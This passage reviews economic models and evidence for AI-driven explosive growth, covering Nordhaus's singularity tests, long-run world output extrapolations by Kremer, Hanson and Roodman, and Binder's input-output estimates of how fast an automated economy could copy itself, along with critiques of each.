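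In an earlier draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. Nobody has checked the estimates against separate historical records, and Jones and Tonetti have not yet repeated the exercise enough times to calculate a margin of error. Their published instructions for motor vehicles refer to "the fraction of farms" that had automated a task, apparently left over from the agriculture version.

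The results are very sensitive to these answers. If the automation rate is half of what ChatGPT reports, machines improve only 0.1 points a year faster than people instead of 3.6, because the baseline is a small difference between two large numbers. Lowering the automation rate by 0.1 points raises the baseline by 0.14 points, which, divided by the capital share, changes how much faster machines improve by 0.4 points.

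Halving the rate only lowers the share of tasks done by machines in 2023 from 81% to 64%. A list of tasks that ChatGPT drew up and scored is hardly strong enough evidence to rule out the lower figure. With the halved rate, the gap between machines and people remains positive in some industries, at 2.0 points in computers and 2.2 in retail, but becomes negative in software.

The elasticity matters too, though less:

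| Assumption | Machines' lead over people, points per year | Productivity growth lost without automation since 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| Elasticity of 0.3 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| Elasticity of 0.3, half the automation rate | 0.1 | Not reported |

A loss of more than 100% means productivity would have fallen. The main estimates have also changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti estimated machines' lead at 5 points or more and the loss at essentially all productivity growth. A month later, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their Princeton talk, attributed about half of past economic growth to automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes the paper as using an elasticity of 0.2, which would put the loss between 57% and 87%.

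The official data support part of the story without relying on ChatGPT. Measured in the standard way, US capital became about 1% less effective each year while labour became more effective, as one would expect if firms were spreading their capital over a growing number of tasks. This is good evidence that automation mattered, but the 87% figure is much less certain, as are the simulations of future growth that Jones and Tonetti build on the same estimates.

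### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus looked for signs in US statistics that growth was about to accelerate sharply. He defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. His model reaches that rate because information capital (computers and software) becomes more productive every year and can replace other inputs with an elasticity of substitution above one. Its share of income therefore rises towards 100%. Output then becomes proportional to capital, as in the AK model, except that A, the output per unit of capital, keeps growing.

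In his example, the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth is unremarkable for decades and becomes explosive after about 70 years, although technology never improves any faster. Wages also soar, while labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

An economy on this path should leave traces in the statistics long before growth explodes. Nordhaus checked for six:

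| Test | Result | Projected date |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth speeding up | Failed | None |
| Capital share rising | Passed | About 2100 |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Failed | None |
| Information capital becoming a larger part of all capital | Passed | More than a century away |
| Rapid productivity growth hidden by poor measurement | Failed | None |

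The date of 2100 comes from extending the trend in the capital share linearly. In Nordhaus's example, growth passes 20% a year when the capital share reaches 80%. The US share was about 40% and had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, so at that rate it would reach 80% in about 85 years. Fitting the trend to other periods moves the date by up to 20 years either way. Information capital passed its test mostly because of software and other intellectual property, as the share of computer hardware had recently declined.

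More recent figures barely change this. In Jones and Tonetti's data, the capital share rose by 0.39 percentage points a year from 2000 to 2023, and at that pace it would reach 80% in about 2120. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now makes monthly updates to a set of indicators based on Nordhaus's. As of 1 July 2026, its *Tracking the economic singularity* reported no decisive evidence of a transformation.

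Productivity has changed more than the other indicators. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade (Fortune, 2026). His estimate followed a revision that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. One year of faster growth does not establish a trend, and US productivity grew at a similar pace for most of the decade after 1995 without leading to explosive growth.

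The tests are more useful for detecting a take-off than for predicting one. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* accepts them as evidence against an early singularity, but adds that they rest on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a very particular view of technological change. Hanson titled his blog post on the paper *Failed Singularity Model*, which implies that the data count against Nordhaus's model in particular and leave other routes to rapid growth open.

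Capital can come to earn all income, or growth can explode, even if the elasticity is below one. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as firms gather data. The machines eventually do every task and capital earns all income, even though the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth can explode with an elasticity of only 0.3 once machines have taken over the last task. A low elasticity in past data is therefore weak evidence about an economy in which machines can do everything.

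A take-off might not give decades of warning either. In Hanson's own model, growth jumps as soon as machines become cheaper than workers, so the productivity test would still have been negative a year earlier.

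## Extrapolating the doubling times of the world economy

Nordhaus searched a few decades of US statistics for signs of a take-off. Other researchers go back thousands of years, look for a pattern in the growth of the whole world economy, and extend it into the future. In Davidson's quick version, world output first grew by more than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, by more than 0.3% around 1400 and by more than 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took about 6,400 years and the second about 500, so a third, to 30% a year, could be only decades away.

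Taken literally, this pattern has already failed. The second rise was about 13 times quicker than the first. If the third had been quicker by the same factor, it would have taken about 40 years, and the world economy would have been growing by 30% a year in the 1940s. A forecast needs more than three data points and a reason to expect growth to keep accelerating.

### The record since 10,000 BCE

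Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, put together estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. They imply these doubling times:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 15,000 years |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07% | 950 years |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 0.2% | 420 years |
| 1500–1820 | 0.3% | 220 years |
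| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 82 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950–1970 | 4.9% | 15 years |
| 1970–2019 | 3.5% | 20 years |

Most of the early figures are inferences. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplied 4 million people by $400 a year, an estimate of bare subsistence in 1990 prices. The economist Brad De Long, who built an earlier series, admits that this kind of inference amounts to making data up "out of thin air", but explains the reasoning in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014). A well-fed preindustrial population can double every generation, yet world population grew by only 0.07% a year from 5000 BCE to 1345, so most people must have had barely enough to live on. Skeletons also suggest this, with men averaging about 63 inches in height compared with 69 today.

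The population figures are uncertain too. Roodman uses an error margin of ±75% for the year 1. If output that year was a third lower than the estimate, the doubling time over the next thousand years was about 830 years instead of 1,600. If it was 50% higher, the economy hardly grew in that time.

### More people, more ideas

The best-known explanation of the acceleration comes from Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Output depends on technology A and population P:

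Y = A × P^a

The exponent a is below one because land is fixed, which gives labour diminishing returns. Kremer assumed, as Thomas Malthus had, that population grows when income per person is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Better technology therefore leads to more people, who end up no richer. If a is two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

More people then produce more ideas. Each person has the same small chance g of inventing something, and everyone can use the invention, so technology grows at the rate g × P. Putting the two steps together gives

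growth rate of population = g × P/(1 − a)

A population twice as large therefore grows twice as fast. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, the next 250, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years, so the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. This is called hyperbolic growth, whereas exponential growth has a fixed doubling time and never reaches infinity.

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and predicted, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. In 2019 world population was 7.6 billion and growing by only about 1% a year.

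Still, the curve fit the past well. Across 37 periods from one million BCE to 1990, Kremer found that annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. Population alone accounts for 62 to 92% of the variation in growth rates, depending on how the periods are weighted.

Kremer also used a test that did not depend on world totals. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have been technologically ahead when Europeans arrived.

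| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set g) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology ranked in the same order as land area, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, which is smaller still, died out. This is some of the best evidence for the loop, but it comes from a handful of cases that also differed in climate, crops and animals. The prediction for the Americas is also too low by a factor of six.

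Kremer's model also explains why the acceleration in population ended. People can have children only so fast. Once ideas arrive faster than population can respond, income rises above subsistence, and at high incomes people choose smaller families. Davidson dates this change in the leading economies to about 1880. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

World population grew almost fivefold between 1900 and 2019. Kremer's simplest equation implies that technology should have advanced almost five times as fast in 2019 as in 1900, but it did not. Following Jones, Kremer also considered a version in which ideas get harder to find. In that version, growth still accelerates as long as extra output leads to extra people. Once extra output no longer does so, growth settles at a rate that depends on population growth.

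### Hanson's eras

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, read the same history as a few long eras, each with its own steady growth rate. The model adds up three exponential curves in a way that allows either abrupt or gradual transitions between them. These are the estimates from the draft of May 2000:

| Era | Doubling time | Largest part of the economy from | Speed-up |
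|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | Start of the data, 2 million BCE | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140 times |

The average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. If growth speeds up by a similar factor in the next era, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

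The date is much less certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of world output as hunting or farming, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Hanson got 2067 and 2075 by counting how many times each era's own sector doubled while it was the largest. In the December 2000 revision, Hanson wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" a new era within a century.

Hanson also checked what the model would have forecast with data up to 1900. Its forecast of the industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost exactly right, but its forecast date for industry becoming the largest part of the economy was 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that timing is harder to estimate than growth rates.

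Even the curve's growth rate for 2020 now looks too high. When two eras are equal in size, the curve grows at the average of their rates, which is about 5.5% in this case. By Roodman's figures, world output grew by 3.5% a year in the 2010s. Hanson's series includes De Long's allowance for new kinds of goods, but adding that allowance to the 3.5% raises it only to about 4.2%.

Two transitions are also very few to extrapolate from, and a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Phase transitions and AGI* doubts that the second, the industrial revolution, was a separate event. European incomes had been rising for centuries before it, and it had no single cause comparable to the domestication of plants. The pattern includes no mechanism by which an economy could double in two weeks, and Hanson admitted that it was hard to see in much detail how this could happen.

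### Roodman's date

Roodman returned to the hyperbolic curve but added chance, so that a plague or an early invention can shift everything that follows. In simplified form, the model is

growth rate of output = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

where s reflects how much output people reinvest and how productively, and δ allows for things wearing out. B measures how growth responds to the size of the economy. At zero, growth is exponential on average. Roodman looked for the values that make the recorded path most probable, using 35 observations and giving ancient ones about a third of the weight of modern ones. The estimate of B is 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half.

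In simulations starting from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. Other choices of data give medians from 2041 to 2073. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a less technical account, Roodman puts the 95% range at 16 years either side of 2047. This range is for the median and assumes that the equation is correct. On the same assumption, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, which is not a credible estimate of the real probability.

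Roodman's own checks show that the equation, when fitted only to earlier data, underestimates the size of the economy in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and overestimates it since 1990. Errors would come in runs like this if the industrial revolution had begun a new era, as Hanson proposed, but not if they were random. At the output of 2019, the fitted equation gives growth of about 7% a year, twice the actual rate. To stay on Roodman's curve, output would have to grow by an average of 11% a year from 2019 to 2037, but so far it has grown by about 3% a year.

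The date also gets later as new data come in. With the series ending in 2000, the median was 2031. Adding another 19 years of data made it 16 years later, 2047. De Long's series, also ending in 2000, gives 2022.

Raising or lowering all the ancient figures by their margins of error moves the median only to 2043 or 2050. But this test shifts every figure in the same direction, so it doesn't show what happens if some are too high and others too low. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, one such statistical model's author conceded that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics may be no more informative than verbal argument.

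### Machines in place of births

A better reason to expect faster growth is that machine labour could restore the feedback loop that falling birth rates broke. In a simple example from Roodman, labour, capital, skills and technology each start at one unit and together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. Reinvestment is then four times as large, so each input rises from two units to six, and output reaches 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

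The example depends on labour rising with output, which stops happening when richer people have fewer children. But if machines can do the work, a richer economy can buy more labour. In the new loop Davidson describes, more ideas lead to more output, then to more AI systems, and then to more ideas. This loop could also run faster than the old one. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that, without machine labour, doubling times much below 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility.

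Growth could still accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. Let φ measure how the yield of research spending changes as technology improves. At zero the yield stays the same, and at −3 it falls to an eighth each time technology doubles. Roodman estimates φ at about −3 from US data for 1930 to 2015. If every input except natural resources can expand with output, and resources have an exponent of 0.1 in production, growth accelerates for any φ above −9. If the number of workers is also fixed, the threshold rises to about −1.5. At −3, growth therefore accelerates in the model only once machines supply the labour. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, so that no remaining human task can limit how far the rest of production expands.

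The leading economies have grown steadily for more than a century. This is weak evidence against the loop, because the theory predicts that acceleration stops when births no longer respond to output. Roodman adds that standard models produce steady growth only by assuming that some input grows at a fixed rate, so the steady period could be temporary. But the steady growth is strong evidence against the date of 2047, because that date comes from a curve that assumes the loop never broke.

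That date can be right only if machine labour replaces the missing births very soon. World output up to 2019 can't show whether it will, because the record would look the same whether engineers were going to build such machines in 2035 or in 2135. The record can support a conditional forecast that growth would probably accelerate, and keep accelerating for a time, once output could buy more labour. Davidson would give more weight to recent steady growth when forecasting the near future, and more to the long record when forecasting longer periods.

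## How fast machines could multiply once they replace labour

World history gives some reason to expect faster growth once output can buy more labour, but no reliable estimate of how much faster. The size of the speed-up depends mainly on how long a fully automated economy would take to build a copy of itself.

### When machines can do everything

Trammell and Korinek begin with the extreme case of perfect substitution, in which output is

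Y = AK + BL

Here K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers and B is what one worker makes in a year. A is what one machine makes in a year. If we count output in machines, A is the number of machines one machine can build in a year.

With s again the share of output saved and δ the share of machines that wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at the rate

sA − δ + sBL/K

The last term, the workers' contribution, shrinks towards zero as machines multiply. That leaves the growth rate of the AK model, sA − δ.

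Suppose that 100 workers make one unit each, a machine also makes one unit, people save 40% of output and 10% of machines wear out each year. Starting without any machines, the economy develops like this:

| Years | Output | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 5 | 564 | 18% |
| 10 | 2,645 | 4% |
| 20 | 53,757 | 0.2% |

Growth settles at a continuous rate of 30% a year. The workers together still earn 100 units, as much as at the start. Their share falls because only the machines' output grows.

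Pascual Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, derives an equation of this form instead of assuming it. In the model, firms automate all the work that would otherwise hold back growth as computing power expands. Output then rises in proportion to computing power, and wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could do the same work.

Wages can also fall. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which robots make some goods alone and workers make others with equipment. When robots become more productive, owners turn equipment into robots, which leaves each worker with less equipment. When equipment earns a third of the income in the workers' sector, wages rise only if the workers' technology improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

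Even when machines substitute perfectly for labour, a low A or a low saving rate can keep the growth rate, sA − δ, close to zero. But if A keeps rising, growth accelerates, and the number of machines might double in one year and triple in the next. Forecasting growth therefore requires measuring A.

### Measuring how fast industry can copy itself

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) takes this measurement from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. The US government compiles detailed tables every five years, most recently for 2017.

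The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. This is the self-reproduction rate, or von Neumann growth rate. Calculating it takes three matrices, each with a row for every good and a column for every industry. (Their customary names, A and B, have nothing to do with the A and B above.)

- **A**, intermediate inputs: how many dollars' worth of each good an industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car.
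- **D**, depreciation: how many dollars' worth of each good an industry needs to replace worn-out capital, again per dollar of output.
- **B**, capital: how many dollars' worth of each good an industry must hold as equipment and buildings to make a dollar of output a year.

Let v be the list of what each industry makes, and I the identity matrix, which leaves v unchanged. If every industry grows at the same rate g, then

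(I − A − D)v = gBv

The left side is what remains of each good after industries replace the materials they use up and the capital they wear out. The right side is the new capital they need to keep growing at rate g. In general, only one value of g solves the equation with every industry producing something, and no other mix of industries can sustain faster growth.

With a single industry, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose a dollar of output uses up $0.50 of inputs, wears out $0.05 of capital and requires a capital stock of $0.75. That leaves $0.45 of each dollar for new capital, so the growth rate g is 0.45/0.75 = 0.6 a year, and the economy doubles in 1.2 years. In the AK model, this means each dollar of capital earns $0.67 a year after the cost of materials, 6.7% of capital wears out each year, and owners save everything.

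With two industries, the equation also determines the mix of goods the economy makes. Suppose that making $1 of materials a year uses up $0.20 of materials and requires $1 of machines, that making $1 of machines a year uses up $0.40 of materials and requires $0.50 of machines, and that nothing wears out. An economy that makes $2 of machines a year then needs $1 of materials a year, $0.80 to make the machines and $0.20 to make the materials. This production requires a stock of machines worth $2, so the economy grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year. If it made more materials, the surplus would pile up unused.

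### What the US tables imply

Binder first applies the equation to 398 US industries as if labour were free, then adds the machines that would replace it. A $30,000 robot working around the clock does the work of about four full-time employees, who each cost $70,000 a year, so replacing each dollar of yearly pay for physical work takes about 10 cents' worth of robots.

The AI that controls the robots and does the office work runs in data centres. Binder relies on an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 computer operations a second. On that estimate, a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers. This adds about 5 cents of computing equipment per dollar of pay.

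The growth rate also depends on how many hours a day factories run. In the table, "emergency" means they run day and night with breaks for maintenance, as in wartime, and "nonstop" means they run without breaks. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Continuous growth rate per year | Current hours | Emergency | Nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing at cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
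| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an automated economy to run between the emergency and nonstop levels. If it reinvested everything, it would grow at a continuous rate of 0.59 to 0.95 a year, so output would rise by 80 to 160% each year and double every 9 to 14 months. If some output were consumed, doubling would take 1.2 to 2.2 years.

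Today's economy uses the same equipment but grows by only 2 or 3% a year. Binder explains that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Investing more would achieve little because there would be no workers for the extra factories.

Delays slow growth because capital under construction produces nothing while the rest of the economy expands. In an economy growing at rate g, waiting τ years for a building multiplies its effective cost by e^(gτ). At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, a six-month wait adds about a third to that cost. Binder assumes average waits of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Builders use materials gradually, so a six-month average wait corresponds to a construction time of about a year. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

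Growth falls less than proportionally as the cost of replacing workers rises. If robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computing, growth at emergency hours would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 before accounting for delays. But Carlsmith's plausible range for computing extends to about a hundred times the central estimate, so this test covers only part of that uncertainty.

Other rich countries give similar results. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, using coarser tables with 45 industries and assuming current operating hours. Excluding Ireland and Britain, whose data are unreliable, the growth rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany (doubling in 1.8 years) to 0.68 in France (doubling in one year), with an average of 0.54. The comparison doesn't include China, the world's largest manufacturer, but Binder expects its rate to be somewhat higher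 because its industry uses more labour relative to capital.

### Methods that use less capital

All these estimates assume that robots take over existing jobs and change nothing else. Binder considers this conservative because firms chose today's methods when labour was expensive. In a fully automated economy, robots and computers would do a worker's job for about 8% of the current wage, and fast growth would make it costly to tie up capital.

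Binder therefore looked for ways to produce the same goods with less capital. The most obvious is to stop building what only human workers need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Combined with shorter construction times, that gives growth of 0.88 a year at emergency hours. Firms could also run average factories more like the best ones, and use more robots and less specialised machinery.

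Finally, they could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. An economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine that lasts that long does most of its work after it has become a negligible part of the capital stock. All four changes together raise the growth rate to 1.28 per year, so the economy doubles every six and a half months.

The evidence for the last three changes is weaker. The engineering limits on how cheaply firms could build each kind of equipment came from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and no measurements support them. Binder estimated how far firms would shift from machinery to robots by extrapolating from their responses to small changes in wages, but here the cost of labour falls by more than 90%.

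Older production methods would also allow faster growth. Binder finds that the US self-reproduction rate has more than halved since 1947, although workers have become far more productive. Both trends come from replacing workers with machinery, which made sense when labour was scarce. A steel mill of 1947 might have employed fifty workers where a modern one employs five, but it tied up less capital per ton of steel. The self-reproduction rate counts only capital, so it was higher with the older methods.

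In the one-industry example, suppose firms double the capital behind each dollar of output, from $0.75 to $1.50. Depreciation then doubles too, from $0.05 to $0.10, and annual growth falls from 0.6 to 0.4/1.5, or about 0.27.

Since 1950, capital in the US economy as a whole has grown only slightly faster than output, or slightly slower by Nordhaus's figures. The self-reproduction rate probably fell more because it gives most weight to heavy industry, where machinery replaced workers on the largest scale.

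Binder found 97 goods, such as aluminium and electricity, that are similar enough across the decades to compare. For each good, the model uses the cheapest method from five sets of tables between 1947 and 2017. Using only the most comparable goods and leaving out what human workers need gives a growth rate of 1.12 a year. Using all 97, with better management and shorter-lived equipment, gives 1.69 to 1.84.

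Binder's central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, which means the number of machines doubles every four to eight months. The evidence is much better for eight months than for four. Both figures depend on owners reinvesting everything, and neither accounts for raw materials becoming more expensive.

### A simpler estimate

Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, reached a similar doubling time with much simpler arithmetic in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they have. If new factories started work at once and helped build the next ones, doubling would take 1.4 years, before allowing for wear. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to improve the use of machines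 two- to fourfold, and conclude that doubling would take about a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar's second method starts from a $100,000 robot. It works three times as many hours as a person and is twice as productive, so it does work worth $240,000 a year and pays for itself in five months. That estimate is too optimistic, because the robot's price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If owners normally spread this cost over ten years but the number of robots doubles every year, each robot's share is about ten times as large. Building factories in weeks would also be very expensive. They therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers.

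Their agreement with Binder is weaker support than it looks, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method and put less weight on the second. They are also less certain than the one-year figure suggests. They conclude in their appendix that the first doublings would probably take "a few years, rather than months or decades". For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

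Davidson and Hadshar also describe an earlier stage, in which AI directs human workers through cameras and microphones. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs. The threefold gain from better-run firms looks far too high. Binder's figures for US factories suggest that good management could close only about a third of the gap between average plants and the best tenth, which would raise output by roughly 12%.

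After the first doublings, Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers gain experience. Judging by other industries, the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and the first three took a year each, growth would be hyperbolic and reach infinity after six years. Physical limits would intervene long before that. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the shortest possible doubling time is days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but they don't depend on heavy industry, such as steel mills, as robot production does.

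### Who would buy the output?

An economy that doubles every year would soon produce more than people seem likely to want. Samuel Hammond raises this problem in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). If owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, he argues, production would outgrow consumption, profits would collapse, and the new factories would end up like China's empty "ghost cities".

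In Binder's calculation, other firms buy the output, because every expanding industry needs machines and buildings. But owners will pay for factories only if they expect to want what the factories eventually make. The practical question is how much of their income they would reinvest. In the one-industry example, where income is what remains of output after paying for materials, growth depends heavily on the answer:

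| Share of income reinvested | Continuous growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.07 | 10 years |
| 50% | 0.27 | 2.6 years |
| 100% | 0.60 | 1.2 years |

Americans now invest about 20% of their output. At that rate, even full automation would produce growth of only 7% a year in this example. Growth of 30% a year, the usual definition of explosive growth, would require reinvesting about half of output.

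Owners would have a strong reason to save more, because capital would earn a much higher return. Binder uses a standard formula from economics, named after Frank Ramsey, for how fast people would choose to let consumption grow:

g = (r − ρ)/η

Here r is the self-reproduction rate, ρ is how much people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Estimates of η run from about 1 to 2. Binder's growth rates that account for consumption correspond to an η of 1.5 and a discount rate of about 10% a year, which is high enough to allow for a serious risk of catastrophe. With r at 0.59, people would reinvest a little over half of what remains of output after replacing worn-out capital. If η were 2, growth would be about 0.25 a year, with a doubling time of 2.8 years.

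Elsewhere, Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months if owners reinvest half, which implies a self-reproduction rate of about 0.83 a year. At a rate of 0.59, doubling would take 28 months. In either case, the supply of goods going to consumers would double as often as the number of machines.

Saving also depends on who owns the machines. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live on capital income tend to save more than wage earners, so a falling labour share could raise saving. But it could lower saving if retirees owned most of the capital.

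In Forethought's July 2026 interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder expects competition to keep investment high and argues that this makes a policy of slow growth unstable. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvests only half. After two years, the country that reinvests everything produces about twice as much as the other. This gives rival governments a good reason to invest, but other owners may prefer to consume more.

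Consumers' wants would not limit the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or at least three doublings. But people would need income to buy these goods, and if machines substitute perfectly for labour, nearly all income goes to the machines' owners.

### Physical output and GDP

Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into gross domestic product (GDP). The two could grow at very different rates, because statisticians weight the growth of each good by its share of spending, and that share often falls as the good gets cheaper, as happened with computers. If machine-made goods grew by 60% a year but accounted for only 20% of spending, and the rest did not grow, GDP would grow by about 12%. Trammell goes further in an interview with the research group Epoch AI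 and argues that "real GDP is not a quantity".

Trammell and Korinek's survey includes a case in which machines multiply without workers but consumer goods still require labour. If consumer goods are produced according to a Cobb-Douglas function in which capital earns a third of the income, consumption grows only a third as fast as capital. Capital could then grow by 60% a year and consumption by 20%, while workers kept two thirds of the income in that sector. If capital were a poorer substitute for labour in making consumer goods, consumption would eventually grow only as fast as workers' own productivity.

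Binder replies that military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much gets built, whatever its price, which is a good reason to measure physical output. But he also writes that, if full automation happens, economists who expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth will be wrong by a factor of ten. Those economists are forecasting GDP, so his calculation of physical output can't show this on its own.

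### Hammond's objection to AK models

Hammond also doubts that returns to capital can stay constant. The AK model is the special case of Y = AK^α where α is exactly one. If α is even slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually stop any growth that comes from accumulation alone, and if it is higher, output becomes infinite in finite time. Hammond calls this a knife edge and regards AK models as toys.

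The knife edge matters much more for growth over centuries than for the first few doublings. Here is how fast capital grows in the one-industry example for different values of α, starting from 0.6 a year in each case and reinvesting everything:

| Value of α | After 3 doublings of capital | After 10 doublings of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

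Ten doublings make the capital stock about a thousand times larger. If α is 0.95, the stock would still be growing far faster than any economy today.

There is also a good argument for an α close to one. Adding machines normally brings diminishing returns because the number of workers is fixed. If machines do the work, a second factory with its own robots should make about as much as the first, apart from the effects of scarce land and minerals. Hammond's counterexample is Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrants keeps their pay low. But this happens when other inputs don't keep up with labour, and an automated economy would expand its robots, factories and power stations together.

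Another objection is that one firm's experience is weak evidence about the whole economy. A pizzeria may become more productive as it grows, but people eventually tire of pizza and want hamburgers. Hammond raises this against models in which research makes growth accelerate, including Davidson's. It is weaker against Binder's later work, which models industries separately, assumes constant returns in each and leaves out research.

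Hammond's strongest evidence is that migrants from poor countries close more than 40% of the wage gap with Americans almost as soon as they move to the United States. Their skills have not changed, so American technology and institutions must account for much of the gap. Binder's figures describe US industry, so they already reflect that technology and those institutions. They can't show whether courts, banks and planning offices that serve an economy growing by 2 or 3% a year could serve one that doubles. Hammond expects AI to speed up growth considerably, perhaps dramatically for a time, but struggles to imagine growth of 30% a year lasting.

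### How good are the capital data?

The self-reproduction rate depends on how much capital each industry needs. Binder's data cover 398 industries, but the government reports capital stocks for only about 70 broader groups. The calculation therefore assigns every machinery maker the same amount of capital per dollar of output, whether it makes machine tools or air conditioners. It also averages chip factories, which need extremely expensive equipment, with the rest of the electronics industry, which could hide a bottleneck in chips.

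Binder also approximates robots, treating their inputs as a mixture of machinery, electronics, motor vehicles and electrical equipment, and assuming that a robot factory needs as much capital as a car factory. The figures for all industries include equipment, buildings and some public infrastructure, but leave out software and patents.

Better data could move the rate in either direction. In the one-industry example, 25% more capital per dollar of output would lengthen the doubling time from 14 months to 18. With everything reinvested, growth would fall to about 30% a year only if the true capital requirement were twice the estimate. An error that large is conceivable for a single industry such as chipmaking, but less likely for heavy industry as a whole. If owners reinvested only half, a much smaller error would lower growth to that rate.

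### Possible and likely

Vasco Grilo (2026), who reposted the Forethought interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. This criticism is fair, and Binder concedes part of it in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, which is a claim about technology, and that they may be right.

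Binder's argument requires robots to take over only mining, construction, manufacturing and power generation. People could go on working as doctors or babysitters without slowing the growth of industry. But no existing robot can do all the jobs in a mine or on a building site, and input-output tables contain no information about when one will.

The self-reproduction rate also applies only to an economy with the right mix of industries. Machinery makes up 17% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, compared with 1% in the United States today.

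## How long it takes to build the first machine workforce

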